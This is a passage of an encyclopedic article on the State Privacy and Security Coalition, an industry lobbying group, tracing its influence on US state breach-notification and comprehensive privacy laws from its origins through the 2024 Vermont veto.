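# The State Privacy and Security Coalition: industry lobbying on state privacy and AI bills

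## What the coalition is, and its early work on data breach laws

The State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC) is a lobbying group that represents large companies before state legislatures and regulators in the United States. In February 2026 testimony to the Maryland Senate, it reported having over 30 companies and seven trade associations as members, from retail, telecommunications, technology, cars, health care and payment cards. It lobbies on personal data laws, which govern what companies may collect about people, what they must tell those people, when they must disclose a breach, and who can sue the companies. In recent years it has also lobbied on children's online safety and AI.

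States write most privacy law because Congress has not. Broad federal privacy bills failed in 2022 and again in 2024, according to *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One. In 2018, California became the first state to pass a comprehensive privacy law, which governs how most businesses handle personal data, not just one sector or one kind of data. By early 2026, the coalition counted 20 states with such a law.

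Politico's *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* (2024) traced the coalition's lobbying on privacy bills to at least 32 states. How much it changed there is in dispute. R.J. Cross, who directs a campaign against data sales at the advocacy group PIRG, estimated in The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* that the coalition got private lawsuits out of the bills in "just about" every state where it lobbied. The coalition's lawyer, Andrew Kingman, emphasizes the laws that passed and points out that over half of the US population now has some privacy protection.

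### Origins

The coalition started in about 2004 as a loose, unnamed group of internet companies. The early group included Google, Yahoo, AOL and eBay, and it first united to oppose an anti-spyware bill in Utah. Jim Halpert, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, became lead counsel. According to ClickZ's *Google, AOL and Others Make State Policy Coalition Official*, members held a weekly call, and Halpert and his colleagues drafted model bills and letters to legislators, hoping to make state laws more alike. Halpert worked at the state level because there was far more activity there than in Washington, and bills moved faster.

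Incorporation changed little. An AOL executive called it "pro forma". Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, said it made billing easier for members who already shared costs, though he thought it also gave the coalition "a brand, an identity".

Cross says the coalition was founded in 2008, shortly after Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act. The year fits the incorporation, but the order is wrong. ClickZ's article is undated, but its references to an April 7 letter, Utah hearings "this March" and a 2007 Utah trademark law passed the previous year suggest it was written in spring 2008. The coalition's first tax filing is also for 2008. The governor of Illinois signed the biometric act in October 2008, after the companies had incorporated and about four years after they began cooperating. The act may have given them a fresh reason to worry about private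 lawsuits, but it did not bring them together.

Early on, the coalition opposed a New York bill against using sensitive personal information to target ads. Halpert told the sponsor that the bill was "unnecessary" and "most likely unconstitutional", and asked for self-regulation or federal action instead. Another early fight was in Utah, where the trademark law threatened search advertising. Companies including Google negotiated amendments and were pleased with the result. The general counsel of 1-800 Contacts, a Utah company on the other side of the dispute, compared the group to the robber barons.

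### Members, money and lawyers

The coalition had 25 technology and media companies and six trade associations as members in 2015, according to *Written Testimony of Jim Halpert* (Halpert, 2015). It had 27 companies when Ryan Sulkin (2017), another DLA Piper lawyer, testified for it in Minnesota, and 29 when Halpert addressed the New York Senate (*Statement of Jim Halpert*, 2019). The coalition reported 30 companies and eight associations in its February 2020 testimony in Maryland. The total has barely changed since, but the mix of industries has changed more. Retailers had joined by 2017, carmakers and payment card companies by 2020, and health care by 2026. Kingman calls this breadth the coalition's "secret sauce" because legislators hear the same message from several industries at once.

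None of these statements names a member. Politico identified Amazon, Google, Meta, Target and General Motors. Zeng and colleagues add Comcast, NetChoice and TechNet, the last two of which are trade associations for technology companies. No full list of members appears in the coalition's testimony, its lobbying registrations or the tax data that the news organization ProPublica has extracted.

Tax data in ProPublica's *State Privacy And Security Coalition Inc* class the group as a business league and show revenue of $480,000 in 2010, about $1.03 million in 2019 and $1.86 million in 2024. Most of the growth came after 2019, as privacy bills spread from state to state. Nearly all the 2024 revenue is classed as payment for services, presumably members' dues. If about 37 members split it evenly, each paid about $50,000. By comparison, Amazon alone spent $2.3 million on lobbying of all kinds in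 Washington State in 2019, by Zeng and colleagues' count. The coalition is a cheap way for a large company to have a lawyer in statehouse debates on privacy, and only one of the lobbying channels such a company pays for.

The filings report no salaries or directors' pay, and they list the directors without their employers. The coalition ended 2023 with $1.36 million in net assets and took in $416,000 more than it spent in 2024, yet it reported zero assets at the end of 2024. According to ProPublica, it is also missing from the tax authority's latest list of exempt organizations. A move to a new legal entity would explain both facts, but this is a guess, and the coalition was still testifying under the same name in February 2026.

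Lobbying registers add little. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *State Privacy & Security Coalition* page has annual reports for 2020, 2022 and 2023. In Wisconsin, the coalition disclosed that it had contacted officials about a consumer data bill in September 2025, then reported zero dollars and zero hours of lobbying for the whole year, according to the State of Wisconsin's *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc*. The Wisconsin register therefore identifies the bill that interested the coalition but doesn't show how much work it did on it.

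Outside lawyers do that work. Halpert was the coalition's general counsel for more than a decade and later became general counsel of the White House's cybersecurity office. Kingman, who had earlier traveled around Massachusetts persuading town officials to grant AT&T cell tower permits, began working for the coalition in 2018 at DLA Piper. He left the firm in 2021 and has represented the coalition through his own firm, Mariner Strategies, since 2022. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group that has hosted him as a speaker, describes the coalition as one of his clients. A second lawyer, William C. Martinez, also signed the 2026 Maryland testimony. Politico reports that Kingman has never been an employee of the coalition, though the tax data lists an Andy Kingman as a director for the first two months of 2022.

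Halpert thought it was hopeless to try to kill every bill in every state, and that it made more sense to steer legislators toward a text companies could accept. Kingman later took the same approach in negotiations over comprehensive privacy laws.

### Complaints about the name and the overlap

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana who sponsored a privacy law there, called the coalition's name a "misnomer". "Doesn't that sound like a coalition for states that want privacy?" he asked The Record. His complaint has some support in the Wisconsin registration, where the coalition describes itself as a multi-industry group offering expertise to policymakers who want to "strengthen" their privacy and security laws. A legislator could read that description without realizing that the group regularly opposes such laws.

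Sara Love, a Democratic delegate in Maryland, objected to the number of groups opposing her privacy bill. NetChoice, TechNet, the coalition and lobbyists for individual companies all appeared. Love called this "quadruple-dipping" because she saw them as the same companies under different names, making opposition look wider than it was. The membership lists that Zeng and colleagues compiled support her point for the largest firms. Amazon and Google belong to all three groups, and they are also represented in the coalition through NetChoice and TechNet, which are themselves members. But the coalition also includes carmakers, retailers and card companies with interests of their own, so Love goes too far in saying that the groups are "all basically the same".

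Kingman says he is open about whom he represents. He told Politico that he is not neutral, but that he tries "to be an honest broker and explain the consequences". Lisa Keim, a Republican state senator in Maine who consulted him on her own bill, agreed that he "definitely is very honest about who he's representing". He opens his testimony by saying that he speaks for companies. But a legislator who meets Kingman is better placed to know who is behind the lobbying than one who sees only the coalition's name on a list of opponents, or one who hears from local businesses without knowing that he has been advising them, as happened in Vermont in 2024.

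### Who may sue

The coalition's most consistent demand is about enforcement. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law. Exclusive attorney general enforcement means that only the state's attorney general may bring a case. Many bills also contain a right to cure, which gives a company time to fix a violation and avoid a penalty.

The Illinois biometric act shows why companies care so much about the first of these. It requires a company to get consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. If an employer took fingerprints from 10,000 workers for a time clock without asking for consent, the workers could claim $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness, plus legal fees, counting one violation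 per worker. A single $1,000 claim would rarely be worth a lawyer's time, but a class action combining 10,000 of them would be.

If only the attorney general could enforce the act, the same workers could claim nothing under it. The employer's risk would depend on whether the attorney general's office, which has many other laws to enforce, chose to take up the case. The office might seek a large penalty, so the employer's potential liability would not necessarily be smaller. But if the law also gave the employer a right to cure violations, the employer might be able to wait for a warning, then start asking for consent and pay nothing.

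Halpert argued to the New York Senate against private suits, saying that privacy duties are so "intensely operational" that businesses will almost inevitably make innocent mistakes, and class actions would punish those too. In Maryland a few months later, Kingman cited a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, itself a business lobby, which found that plaintiffs rarely recover anything in privacy cases. He also cited a study of over 150 federal class actions, none of which ended in a final judgment for the plaintiffs on the merits. But the same study found that a third of the cases settled, which is when companies usually pay, and it covered class actions in general, not privacy cases specifically. The figures reasonably support the claim that class members get little money, but they don't show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful, which is another reason for allowing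 private suits.

Kingman also wrote that no state that had seriously considered such a law, including California, had accepted a private right of action. But California's 2018 law does allow class actions over data breaches. Halpert had been more exact than Kingman, identifying this as the one core right in the law that he thought was a bad idea.

### Breach notification laws

The coalition's earlier work included data breach laws. A breach notification law requires a company to tell people when it loses control of their personal information. California passed one in 2002. It covers residents whose unencrypted information was exposed, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. All fifty states and the District of Columbia now have such a law, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General.

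These statutes differ on several points that affect how often a company must notify its customers. The definition of personal information determines which leaks are covered. Some states require notice only if a breach is likely to cause harm. Encrypted data is usually exempt because a thief without the key cannot read it. The statutes also differ on the deadline, with some setting a fixed number of days and others requiring only that companies avoid unreasonable delay. Many states also require companies to notify the attorney general or another agency.

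Halpert told Hawaii legislators in February 2015 that the coalition had "worked actively on nearly all of the 47 breach notice laws" then in force. He did not say what it had changed in them. His testimony on the Hawaii bill shows how the coalition worked, because he attached the bill's full text with his edits and footnotes. The bill proposed to add medical information, health insurance information and online login details to the state's definition of personal information, and to set a 45-day limit for notice. Halpert did not oppose the bill but asked for three changes.

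For payment cards, Halpert wanted the first change to require notice only when a card number leaked together with any access code or password needed to use it, since nobody can process a payment with the number alone. He also asked the legislators to delete a phrase covering any information in a person's insurance application and claims history, which he called vague because it would include names, addresses and birth dates that may already be public. The last change concerned stolen passwords, for which the bill would have had companies send the standard letter advising people to watch their bank statements and credit reports. Halpert proposed an electronic notice instead, telling people to change the password immediately on that site and any other where they had used it.

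That last proposal looks better for consumers than the text it would have replaced. The other two would have cut the number of notices, and both rest on the premise that a leak matters when it creates a risk of identity theft or fraud. In effect, Halpert was proposing to add a harm test to the definition of personal information. Three months later, the privacy lawyer Laura Moy (2015) argued against harm tests before a committee of the US House of Representatives. She said that it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular breach, and that a company loses time analyzing the risk when it could be warning people. The company may also lack the information to judge the risk, or the incentive to judge it honestly. She also objected that a test limited to financial harm leaves out all other kinds of harm.

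Halpert did not ask for changes to the 45-day limit or to the exemption for encrypted data, which was already in Hawaii's law. He also made no requests about notice to officials.

The coalition's influence on the laws that states later passed is hard to find. Its request for a password notice most closely matches a statute, but Halpert cited California's existing breach law as his model. Meanwhile, states kept expanding the types of data their laws covered. Vermont's law had covered four, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Vermont Updates Its Data Breach Notification Law* (2020). An amendment that the governor signed in March 2020 added passport and taxpayer numbers, genetic data, some health information, and biometric data used to identify or authenticate a person, according to WBK's *State Regulatory Developments*. Deadlines have tightened too. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data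 Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of every state, describes a move toward specific deadlines in 2025. These laws could have expanded even if the coalition had won every edit of the kind that Halpert sought in Hawaii.

The coalition took a harder line when states tried to regulate what companies do with data that has not leaked. In 2017 Congress cancelled federal privacy rules for internet providers, and legislators in more than half the states introduced replacements. That November, Sulkin told a Minnesota commission that the coalition opposed any state action on the subject and that no state had passed such a law that year. He said Minnesota didn't need a new law, partly because existing statutes already let the attorney general "and consumers themselves" take providers to court. That reason seems inconsistent with what the coalition argued later. In June 2018, California passed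 its comprehensive privacy law.

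## Writing the template for state privacy laws, 2018 to 2023

California's 2018 law let residents see the data companies held on them, delete it and stop its sale. The coalition set out to keep other states from copying the law. Kingman called this work the "jewel in the crown of the SPSC" on a 2020 podcast quoted in Politico's *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law*.

Halpert (2019), in *Protecting Consumer Data and Privacy on Online Platforms*, told New York senators that most of the rights in California's law were good but that its text was flawed. He said the law had been drafted in three weeks and contained about 50 errors. He cited an estimate of $55 billion in compliance costs, from a report that the California attorney general's office had commissioned. He also warned that a company might have to make data it never used searchable just to answer requests, and that fraudsters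 could opt out of fraud detection. No other state had copied the law by then. Nevada had adopted only the right to stop data sales, and only for data collected online.

Halpert wanted a uniform federal law. Failing that, he asked states to "color within the lines of California", but in clearer terms. He also wanted them to rule out class actions, avoid regulating what federal privacy law already covered, and make the rules workable for small organizations.

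Halpert was already offering terms in this case, and Kingman made doing so his regular practice. He contacted legislators, often before they had introduced a bill, warned them that businesses were likely to oppose it, and offered to help write a version they wouldn't try to stop. Charlie Fisher of the Oregon State Public Interest Research Group, who sat on a working group with Kingman, described him to Politico as "kind of a good cop to the bad cops of the other industry groups".

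For this method the coalition had to have an acceptable text to offer, and from 2021 it could use Virginia's law. It still tried to block bills, but now it could object that they differed from the template. It asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a bill for that reason, according to *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022), an investigation for the news site The Markup. In Oregon in 2023, it complained that a strong draft departed from other states' laws, according to *State of Privacy 2025* (EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, 2025), a scorecard by two advocacy groups. In Kentucky, Kingman worked to defeat a senator's bill that would have let people sue. Whitney Westerfield, who sponsored strong bills there for several years, recalled that everyone told him to follow Virginia and "no one could explain why Virginia was the model".

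### The Virginia model

The model began with a 2019 bill in Washington State. Zeng and colleagues recount that the bill drew on the European Union's data protection regulation and that lobbyists led by Microsoft narrowed it before it died. Virginia's 2021 law grew out of that bill. Its sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. He granted that the arrangement could look self-serving, but said that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". None of these accounts describes the coalition as taking part in the drafting. The coalition's closest tie to the Virginia law came after it passed, when Halpert, by then the coalition's former general counsel, sat on a ten-member committee that advised on implementing it. The committee had no members from consumer or privacy groups.

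A Connecticut bill from the same year illustrates the model. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) and five other groups called the original version "nearly identical" to Virginia's law. *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2021) applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue by selling data. It exempts nonprofits, universities, government bodies, and banks and hospitals covered by federal financial or health privacy law. The exemption for banks and hospitals covers the whole institution, including data that the federal law may not protect, such as a record of which pages a visitor read on a hospital's website.

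People can see, correct, delete and copy their data. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that feeds into important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job. A company may do these things until a person opts out, and people may have to opt out with each company separately. "Sale" covers only exchanges for money, so it doesn't include a retailer trading its customer list for free market research.

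A company needs consent before it uses sensitive data, which includes data on race, religion, health diagnoses, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location, as well as biometric data that identifies a person. The main limit on other data is a weak form of data minimization, which lets a company collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. The company chooses those purposes itself, so a shopping app that lists advertising as a purpose can collect browsing data for advertising.

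Under the model, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have a right to cure violations. In Virginia, this right has no end date, as a lawyer explained in The Record's *Connecticut inches closer to becoming fifth state with data privacy law*.

### Connecticut

Bob Duff, the majority leader of the Connecticut Senate, introduced a privacy bill in 2020 that would have let people sue, but it died. He recalled in The Markup's *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021) that the hearing room was "literally filled with every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford".

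Connecticut Senator James Maroney based his 2021 privacy bill on Virginia's text. A lobbying alliance of about 50 members worked against it, according to *Connecticut's late, unique press for privacy law falls short* (2021), a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Maroney had made concessions and then added protections that advocates wanted, but he said industry "would not move off of the Virginia model". The Senate passed the bill's provisions as part of a budget bill, by 23 votes to 7, and the House took them out, although Zeng and colleagues write that the bill died in committee. Maroney promised to return with a stronger bill.

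Maroney had reason to distrust Kingman, since lobbyists had blocked his bills for years. But the two began to discuss what the coalition's members could accept, and Maroney gradually came to trust him. Maroney told Politico that the coalition never supported the 2022 bill but "stood down". The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0 and the House 144 to 5, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2022).

The final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Personal Data Privacy and Online Monitoring* (2022), is stricter than the 2021 bill in some respects and weaker in others.

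| Provision | 2021 bill | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "sale" | Exchange for money | Exchange for money or anything else of value |
| Threshold for smaller data sellers | Over 50% of revenue from selling data | Over 25% |
| Consent | No rule on manipulative design | Invalid if a company gets it through a deceptive interface |
| Opt-out from profiling | Covers important decisions generally | Covers only "solely automated" ones |
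| Payment data | Counts toward the 100,000 residents | Doesn't count if used only to complete a payment |
| Free requests to see or change data | Two a year | One a year |

The first three changes favor consumers and the other three favor companies. The change to profiling could matter a great deal. If a lender's software scored an applicant and an employee then approved the refusal, the applicant could have opted out of that scoring under the 2021 bill, but probably not under the 2022 law, because a person took part in the decision.

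The 2022 law also requires companies to honor a universal opt-out, which the last version of the 2021 text had left optional. This is a single browser or device signal that opts a person out of the sale of their data and its use for targeted advertising on every site. The law also added an expiry date to the right to cure. Legislators made some concessions on children's data. Connecticut Public's *CT looks to strengthen data privacy protections* (2022) described a draft under which anyone under 18 would have to opt in to data collection, but the protection that passed stopped at 16, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Data Privacy Bill* (2022).

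Zeng and colleagues say the bill passed "in a much weaker form". That is true compared with Duff's 2020 bill, which would have let people sue, but the law is stronger than the 2021 bill on most of the points that privacy groups cared about. The coalition was not solely responsible for the result. Maroney kept the bill close to the law that Colorado had passed in 2021, and the consumer organization Consumer Reports said it had worked for over a year to help shape the text. No public record ties a particular clause to Kingman. The coalition reported spending only $4,055.50 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022, while Amazon, Google and Meta together reported about $483,000. But Kingman could offer to end the coalition's opposition, which was useful to Maroney given how his earlier bills had fared.

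Consumer Reports (2022) praised the universal opt-out and the expiry of the right to cure in its letter of support, but still asked for a rule limiting companies to the data they need for the service a customer requested. Kingman later cited this support when he pitched the Connecticut model elsewhere. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports objected that his organization had backed the bill as a compromise, to stop a weaker version from passing, and was now pointing out its loopholes in every state. The letter was more favorable to the bill than his account suggests. Politico found that at least seven other states had copied the law by September 2024.

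### Utah

The Utah bill also began with a lawyer for the industry. Senator Kirk Cullimore told Feathers and Ng that in late 2019 a constituent, a lawyer who represented technology companies in California, phoned him and then sent suggested wording, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. Cullimore wouldn't name the lawyer.

The coalition's role became visible in February 2022, when Cullimore presented a replacement text to a Senate committee with help from Anton van Seventer, a coalition lobbyist who appeared as counsel. Van Seventer described the coalition as an "in-the-weeds advisor" on state privacy bills, according to Zeng and colleagues. He said that California's law had cost billions and driven businesses away, and that he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt Utah's approach. The director of TechNet agreed with him in remarks lasting less than 30 seconds. Consumer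 Reports was the only advocacy group to ask for stronger protections at the public hearings. The governor signed the bill in March.

Utah's law protects people less than Virginia's. Utah residents can't correct wrong data about themselves or opt out of profiling for important decisions, and companies don't need consent before using sensitive data, as Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with funding from technology companies, told The Record.

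Of the three negotiations, this one has the clearest evidence that the coalition shaped a bill's text, because its lobbyist helped present the bill and spoke in favor of it. Zeng and colleagues also say that the final version was developed with him. But neither they nor Feathers and Ng compare the replacement with the earlier draft, so it is hard to say what he changed. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had 23 registered lobbyists between them in Utah during the 2021 and 2022 sessions.

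### Montana and Maryland

Zolnikov wanted to bring Connecticut's law to Montana. By his account, industry lobbyists, including Kingman, tried to persuade him to weaken it. They told him that the universal opt-out was unproven, asked for a right to cure that would never expire, and presented several of their changes as minor and technical. Someone then sent him testimony from Maryland in which a lobbyist accepted the Connecticut model, and he told The Record that this "pissed me off."

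The accounts differ on the order of events. Zeng and colleagues say Kingman advocated the Connecticut model in Maryland three months after urging Zolnikov to abandon it. In The Record's account, the Maryland testimony came first, and the industry rebelled when Zolnikov embraced Connecticut's law.

On February 20, 2023, the coalition told a Maryland House committee that it would not oppose a privacy bill if legislators amended it to match Connecticut's law. Four days later, at a Montana Senate committee hearing, Kingman publicly praised Zolnikov's draft. The coalition repeated its Maryland offer to that state's Senate on March 6. The three-month gap therefore can't be counted from the Montana hearing. It fits only if counted from the private lobbying, which Zolnikov remembers starting in December, before he introduced his bill. If he is right, Kingman was arguing against the Connecticut model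 in Montana only weeks before accepting it in Maryland. No letter or email from the private talks is public, so this account of them relies on Zolnikov's memory.

Zolnikov also understood the Maryland testimony to mean that companies would fully support Connecticut's law, but Kingman promised in writing only not to oppose it. The Maryland bill combined Connecticut's provisions with biometric rules from Illinois and a private right of action, so the Connecticut model alone was less strict than what the coalition faced there. In Montana, it was stricter than Utah's law, which was a realistic alternative. Asking for the weakest law available in each state is ordinary bargaining, but it weakens the claim that companies mainly want the same law everywhere. Kingman also called the right to cure in Connecticut's law "integral and critical" without mentioning that it was due to expire.

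Zolnikov asked Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports for help and put the universal opt-out back. He also set the right to cure to expire in April 2026. The coalition lost most of what Zolnikov says it asked for in Montana. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave Montana's law 20 points, close to Connecticut's 22 and well above Virginia's 11 and Utah's 6. California's law scored 69. Both groups are advocates and weight their scores toward the protections they want, but the scores give a sense of how much depended on the choice of model.

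### Counting the lobbyists

Feathers and Ng searched records in the 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet or the coalition while a legislature was considering such a bill. They don't give a separate figure for the coalition. The total probably undercounts these groups' lobbyists, because several states had no up-to-date records. But it may overstate how many worked on privacy, since many states don't make lobbyists disclose which bills they work on. Someone Amazon hired to fight a warehouse tax could be among the 445. In Colorado, where the records are more precise, the five companies had 15 lobbyists who reported working on the privacy bill.

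Politico's count of 32 states covers the coalition alone. Using public records and interviews with legislators, Politico's reporter found that Kingman had worked to block tougher rules or support business-friendly ones in at least 22 of those states. The reporting does not establish where he changed the outcome.

Counting similar bills has a different weakness, because a legislator could write a bill that meets the criteria without hearing from any lobbyist. In April 2021, The Markup found that 14 of 20 pending state bills followed Virginia's framework or were weaker. This group included bills that relied on opt-outs and gave no right to sue, as well as bills that didn't address those points.

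### The argument over a "patchwork"

Companies complain that they face a patchwork of state laws. Kingman told The Record that people deserve clear rights "regardless of the state in which they reside" and that businesses need certainty to plan. He is also proud of how many people now live under a privacy law, which suggests another argument, that a bill companies can accept gives people rights years before a better bill that companies keep defeating. The best example is Connecticut, where bills failed in 2020 and 2021 and the next one passed almost unanimously after the coalition dropped its opposition.

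Differences between laws do cost companies money. Michelle Wilcox DeBarge, a partner at the law firm Wiggin and Dana, told IAPP that even similar laws can force a large company to revisit its privacy notices and vendor contracts. Love, the Maryland delegate, at first accepted the argument for consistency but changed her mind when she considered how companies already adjust to European rules. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) adds that large companies already handle different tax and environmental laws in every state, and that the industry created the patchwork by promoting weak bills after California had acted. The claim about the industry's role has some support. Advocates and legislators told The Record that lobbyists offered the Connecticut and Delaware laws to Democratic states and the Utah and Virginia laws to Republican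 ones, an approach unlikely to produce a single standard.

The patchwork argument also has little to do with the coalition's most consistent demand, that privacy laws not include a private right of action. A state could copy every duty in Connecticut's law and add a private right of action, and companies would need no new notices or opt-out forms. Maryland's 2023 Senate bill came fairly close to this, as Communications Daily (2023) described it as much like Connecticut's law apart from its biometric rules and the right to sue. Industry's objection at the hearing was to the right to sue. Companies may have good reasons to fear lawsuits, but those reasons concern liability rather than differences between state laws.

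Some critics think states would do better to wait than pass a weak law. "In some cases, a weak privacy bill is worse than doing nothing at all," Schwartz told Politico. Color of Change argues that weak laws give people an illusion of privacy, and that the industry could cite them in Congress as the basis for a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones.

Taken literally, "worse than nothing" is hard to defend, because a Virginian can make a company delete data, which people in states without a privacy law usually can't do. The illusion could still do harm if it made people careless, but Color of Change offers no evidence that it does. The political version of the argument is stronger, because legislators who have passed one privacy law may feel that they have dealt with the subject, and each new copy makes the template look more like a consensus. Yet some states have revised their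 laws. In 2025, Oregon banned the sale of precise location data and of data about children under 16. By then, EPIC (2025) was urging Connecticut to strengthen its law. EPIC and Consumer Reports had also written a model bill for other states, using Connecticut's law as the baseline.

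## Stronger privacy bills and children's design codes, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 the coalition was telling some legislators that it could accept Connecticut's law. Sponsors in Maine, Vermont and Maryland wanted stricter rules, especially on data minimization. The stricter approach limits collection to what a company needs for the service a customer has requested, rather than tying it to the purposes the company discloses. A weather app could then use someone's location to show a forecast but not to build an advertising profile, even if its privacy notice disclosed that purpose.

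### Maine's rival bills

Maine legislators had two bills to choose from. Representative Maggie O'Neil, a Democrat, sponsored LD 1977, which required strict data minimization and at first let people sue. Keim, the Republican senator who had consulted Kingman, sponsored LD 1973, which followed the Connecticut model.

Companies were involved in Keim's bill from the start. In January 2023, Meta's lobbyist emailed O'Neil that he was working on it with Keim and a broad group of companies, including the cable company Charter, according to Maine Morning Star's *'Death by a thousand cuts'* (2024). Both companies belong to the coalition. *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* reports that Kingman also persuaded a Maine legislator to base her bill on Connecticut's law instead of California's. The article doesn't name her, but Keim fits the description. O'Neil also had help, from EPIC, and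 Keim complained that Democrats had trusted an out-of-state nonprofit over Maine's own businesses.

Kingman opposed O'Neil's bill in *LD 1977 (Consumer Privacy)* (2023), the coalition's testimony that October. He criticized its drafting, writing that it sorted businesses into seven overlapping categories and used the word "transfer" 111 times without defining it. His deeper objection was that the bill permitted only listed uses of ordinary personal data, while most state laws let a company use such data unless a rule forbids it. By Kingman's reading, a shop would have needed consent to use its own customers' data to advertise to them. He argued that people who face constant requests for consent stop noticing the ones that matter, such as those about reproductive care.

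He asked the committee to work from Keim's bill, which he said still needed "several important changes". He also presented the laws of Connecticut, Utah and nine other states as one template. That overstated their similarity, since Utah's law lacks several of the rights in Connecticut's.

The committee removed the private right of action, which the coalition usually puts first among its objections, from O'Neil's bill. It also exempted several nonprofits but kept the strict data minimization requirements. Businesses still opposed the bill. L.L. Bean, the Maine clothing retailer, argued that it would prevent targeted advertising. The committee added an exemption for such advertising, then removed it after O'Neil objected that the exemption would gut the bill.

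Neither bill passed both chambers, so the coalition avoided a law it disliked but didn't get the one it had asked for. Lobbyists and their employers filed 256 monthly reports on O'Neil's bill and 242 on Keim's, compared with just under 200 on the supplemental budget. The coalition reported $44,216.66 in lobbying, about 11 times what it had reported in Connecticut for 2021 and 2022. O'Neil blamed L.L. Bean for leading the campaign against her bill. The retailer said it had never coordinated with out-of-state interests, and Schwartz of Consumer Reports thought the bills had simply run out of time.

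### Vermont's 2024 bill and the veto

In April 2024, O'Neil, Love, Zolnikov, Westerfield and a former Oklahoma legislator told a Vermont House committee about the lobbying they had faced. Westerfield warned that the coalition, NetChoice and TechNet were working through local chambers of commerce, according to EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*. Kingman used a similar approach in Vermont that spring.

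The Vermont bill, H.121, required strict data minimization, banned the sale of sensitive data, and let people sue large companies. It also contained an age-appropriate design code, which requires companies to consider minors' interests when designing online services that minors are likely to use.

Kingman set out the coalition's objections in *H.121* (2024), a letter dated March 6. He began with private lawsuits, repeating much of his Maine testimony word for word. He also objected to the definition of "consumer", which would have covered people visiting Vermont. He argued that companies would have to track everyone who crossed the state line, and so collect more data to comply with a privacy law. But a company could comply without tracking people by honoring requests from anyone who says they are in Vermont.

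Kingman's last objection was that the bill restricted the ads a company shows its own customers. A ban on using sensitive data for marketing, he wrote, could stop a seller of hair loss treatments from advertising to people who had already bought them. This is a fair example of how a strict rule can block ads that few customers would mind. He asked the committee to remove the right to sue and keep the bill close to Connecticut's and Colorado's laws. He did not mention the design code.

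Legislators didn't know that Kingman was also holding weekly calls with Vermont business groups about how to argue against the bill. On May 6, he emailed the groups and urged them to "push strongly" for exclusive attorney general enforcement. The recipients included the Vermont Chamber of Commerce, the Vermont Retail & Grocers Association and the Vermont Ski Areas Association. Becca White, a Democratic state senator who backed the bill, had noticed that ski resorts said a lot about data privacy but nothing about a land use bill that affected their mountains. She later said the pressure had worked because legislators believed nobody was coordinating it.

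Some local opponents denied any such link. Jim Hall, who ran the retailer Vermont Country Store, told Politico (2024) that he hadn't discussed privacy regulation with big technology companies. Hall also chaired a marketing trade association, and Michael Marcotte, the House committee's chair, wondered whether he was speaking for the store or the association. Senator Kesha Ram Hinsdale, who introduced amendments that loosened the Senate's version, said it was vital to hear from local businesses.

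The legislature passed the bill on May 11 with a limited right to sue intact, and Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June. He wrote that the right to sue would make Vermont "a national outlier", according to Biometric Update's *Vermont governor rejects privacy law that would be among strongest in US*. Loeb & Loeb's *No Privacy for Vermont for Now* (2024) reports that he also objected to the bill's broad definitions and wanted a law more like Connecticut's. He wanted to delay the design code until the courts decided a case about a similar California law, according to NHPR's *Hoping to protect kids from Big Tech, Vermont lawmakers pass 'Kids Code'* (2025). The House voted to override the veto, but Issue One reports that the Senate could not.

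Politico obtained 84 emails urging Scott to veto the bill. Of these, 57 came from businesses that belonged to at least one of the three associations on Kingman's May 6 email.

The May 6 email is good evidence that Kingman coordinated what the associations asked of legislators. It is much weaker evidence about the veto, because he sent it before the bill passed and it concerned the bill's wording. Politico published no message in which he asked anyone to write to the governor. The three associations cover so much of Vermont's economy that many of the emails might have come from their members anyway, and the businesses that wrote may not have known about the calls. The Chamber and the ski association said they couldn't support the bill because it posed challenges for businesses. Neither answered when Politico asked whether they had worked with Kingman.

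The governor's reasons are even harder to trace to the coalition. His objection to private lawsuits and his preference for Connecticut's law match what Kingman asked for. But Tech Policy Press' *Vermont Governor Vetoes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* reports that NetChoice also asked him for a veto, and advertisers did the same in the American Advertising Federation's *Veto Request*. Scott's office didn't comment to Politico. A Republican governor worried about his state's reputation with business could have vetoed the bill without the weekly calls. The calls may have mattered more in the Senate, where White saw colleagues change their minds. In *Senators Listen to Vermont Businesses, Uphold Veto on Data Privacy*, the Chamber claimed some credit for the Senate vote and complained that politicians had dismissed businesses as misinformed or influenced by big technology companies.

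### Maryland's 2024 privacy law

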